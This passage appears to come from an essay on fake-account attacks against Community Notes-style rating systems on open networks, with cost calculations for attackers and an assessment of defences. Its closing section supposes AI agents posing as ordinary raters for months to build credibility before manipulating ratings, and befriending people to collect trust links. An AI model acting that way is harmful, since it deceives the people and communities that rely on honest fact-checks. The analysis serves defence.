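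The model has a filter that removes raters who too often disagree with its final decisions. The filter worked when there were few hostile raters. Once there were enough of them to change the decisions, they agreed with the outcome, so the filter didn't remove them.

The size of the network matters a great deal here. If h people rate honestly, an attacker who wants a share s of all raters needs

a = s·h / (1 − s)

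accounts. The data that Truong and colleagues used had 1.15 million raters, so a 5% share would require about 61,000 accounts and 20% about 288,000. On an open network with 300 active raters, 16 accounts would make up 5% and 75 would make up 20%. Nobody has tested the thresholds on so small a network, but a forger could open 75 Nostr accounts before breakfast.

In the simulation, coordinated suppression cut the share of the targeted side's notes that appeared from about 20% to about 1%. A scorer could watch for such a drop, but it would first have to identify which side each note favored, and the model's own estimates of this became unreliable under attack.

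Influence can also become concentrated without deception. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters supplied about four fifths of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most partisan in the tenth of the notes data where the researchers could identify the politics of a post's author.

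They then reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 notes that X had shown disappeared. That is a lot of influence for ten people, but it doesn't show that they rated dishonestly or that those notes were bad. Removing the same number of ratings from other people would presumably have changed some results too. A small network would depend even more on its busiest raters, and anyone who stole a few of their accounts would gain years of credible history.

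### Asking a random sample

X's newest defense limits the advantage of attackers who choose which notes to rate. Contributors can rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It then calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone. If that score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

An attacker now needs enough accounts for some to be in the sample. If X samples one contributor in a hundred, the attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts. By Selvam and colleagues' estimate, that would raise the cost of manipulating a note from $30 to about $3,000.

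The method depends on X's control over who can join. Suppose a Nostr scorer drew its sample from all the keys it had seen. If h of them belonged to honest raters and a to the attacker, the attacker's expected share of the sample would be

a / (a + h)

whatever the size of the sample. With 5,000 honest raters and 45,000 free keys, he would have 90% of it. Random selection protects against people who volunteer for particular notes, but not against someone who makes up most of the population.

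Bluesky could draw a better sample from the accounts on its own servers, since it can see how and when they signed up. The company would then be the operator who knows the population. An independent scorer could use a smaller list that somebody has already checked, such as a newspaper's subscribers or the members of fifty Mastodon instances whose administrators approve each application. That sample would represent only the people on the list, not the whole network, and clients would have to deliver the requests.

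A small pool of raters also weakens the protection. Suppose a scorer has 300 raters, needs ten requested ratings for each note, and gets replies from half the people it asks. It would have to ask 20 of them, or one in 15, so an attacker would need about 15 times as many accounts rather than 100 times as many. Waiting for the replies would also delay the note.

### Making each account cost something

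Another approach is to make extra accounts difficult or impossible to get. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", at which people meet in person and each gets one online persona. If every party took place at the same hour, the scheme would come close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions, because everyone has one body and could attend only one party. This is a form of proof of personhood, which establishes that an account belongs to a distinct person without necessarily revealing who it is.

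Friedman and Resnick suggested something similar, a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per community, unrelated to their real name. A poll worker could use her pseudonym to rate notes about election fraud without revealing who she is, and anyone a community excluded couldn't return under a new name.

Both schemes still need somebody to check that each person gets only one persona. A dishonest organizer could invent guests, and real guests could sell or lend their personas to the forger. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring one identity per person. People who can't travel to a party, or who live where attending one would be dangerous, would have no say in the notes.

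Deposits are simpler. With 300 honest raters and a $5 deposit per account, the 16 to 75 accounts from the earlier calculation would cost $80 to $375, which might stop a prankster but not a government. A $50 deposit would raise the cost to between $800 and $3,750, which a government could still afford, and many volunteers would leave. Friedman and Resnick warned that entry fees exclude people who get little out of taking part, and people who rate notes as a public service aren't paid for it.

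A scorer could return deposits only to honest raters, but it would need a reliable way to tell them from dishonest ones. Prost designed a system in which reviewers of scientific papers stake some of their reputation on their judgments. In his simulations, disputes over criticism were rarely settled because the necessary evidence was seldom available. A deposit on a note about the polling station would be easier to settle, though usually after the election.

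Invitations rely on relationships that people already have. Limiting their number slows attackers but doesn't stop them. If each member may invite five others, one infiltrator can bring in 5 accounts, those can bring in 25, and those 125. Holding members responsible for the people they invite would help more, because an administrator who exposes one fake account could then suspend the whole branch. Mastodon administrators could have used a record of who invited whom against the Roska Bridge accounts. But such a record also reveals friendships, and police could use it to find a dissident's contacts.

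### Several scorers instead of one

Open networks could also let several scorers compete. A newspaper, a university and an association of Mastodon administrators could each choose its own raters and publish verdicts, and a client could show a note when two of the three approved it. Different readers would see the same notes more often than if everyone had a personal score, and no scorer could decide alone.

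The protection depends on how independent the scorers are. If an attacker can fool each of them with probability p, and their failures are independent, he fools at least two of three with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 10%, this is 2.8%. But if all three use the same public log of ratings and the same formula, the same fake ratings would fool them all, and the figure would stay near 10%. Separate pools of raters would be safer, but they would divide a community that already has too few.

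A forger can also set up scorers, give them respectable names and have them agree with one another, so somebody has to choose which scorers count. Most readers would leave this to the developer of their client, as they do with labelers. The developer would choose among perhaps a dozen organizations with public records, which is much easier than judging thousands of anonymous accounts. Readers who distrusted the choice could add or remove scorers.

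### AI agents that write and rate

Many defenses against fake accounts have relied on human effort being expensive. Selvam and colleagues estimated that a rating costs about five cents, for ten seconds of someone's time at California's minimum wage, and noted that automation could reduce this to almost nothing. An AI agent could also spend six months posting about gardening and rating notes sensibly before its owner used it to manipulate ratings. The dues that Friedman and Resnick described would then deter far fewer people. Agents that befriend people could also collect trust links, which SumUp relies on being scarce.

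Prost suggests limiting each account to what a person could plausibly do. Somebody who reviews a 7,000-word paper five minutes after opening it can't have read it. A scorer could similarly ignore an account that rates 300 notes an hour. But as Prost acknowledges, an attacker with free accounts can spread the work over more of them, so such limits need to be combined with a cost per account.

AI agents could also help defenders by searching the public log for accounts that always rate alike, or by detecting that one side's notes have suddenly stopped appearing. But Truong and colleagues warn that using language models to help write notes might make coordinated manipulation easier. Without proof of personhood, an open network also can't enforce X's rule that only people may rate notes, because a signature looks the same whether a person or a program made it.

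A reader's own agent could check the evidence behind a note instead of counting strangers' ratings, so fake ratings wouldn't affect the result, no matter how many there were. If a note links to a denial from the election office, the agent can check that the denial appears on the office's own domain, look for a recent photo of the school, and explain to the reader what it found.

This would again produce personal verdicts, but Ana's and Ben's agents would be more likely to agree with each other than their friends are, because both would check the same sources. The forger would probably respond by faking sources instead of votes, for example with an official-looking website and a dozen invented eyewitnesses. If most agents ran on the same company's model, one trick that worked on that model could mislead nearly all of their users at once.
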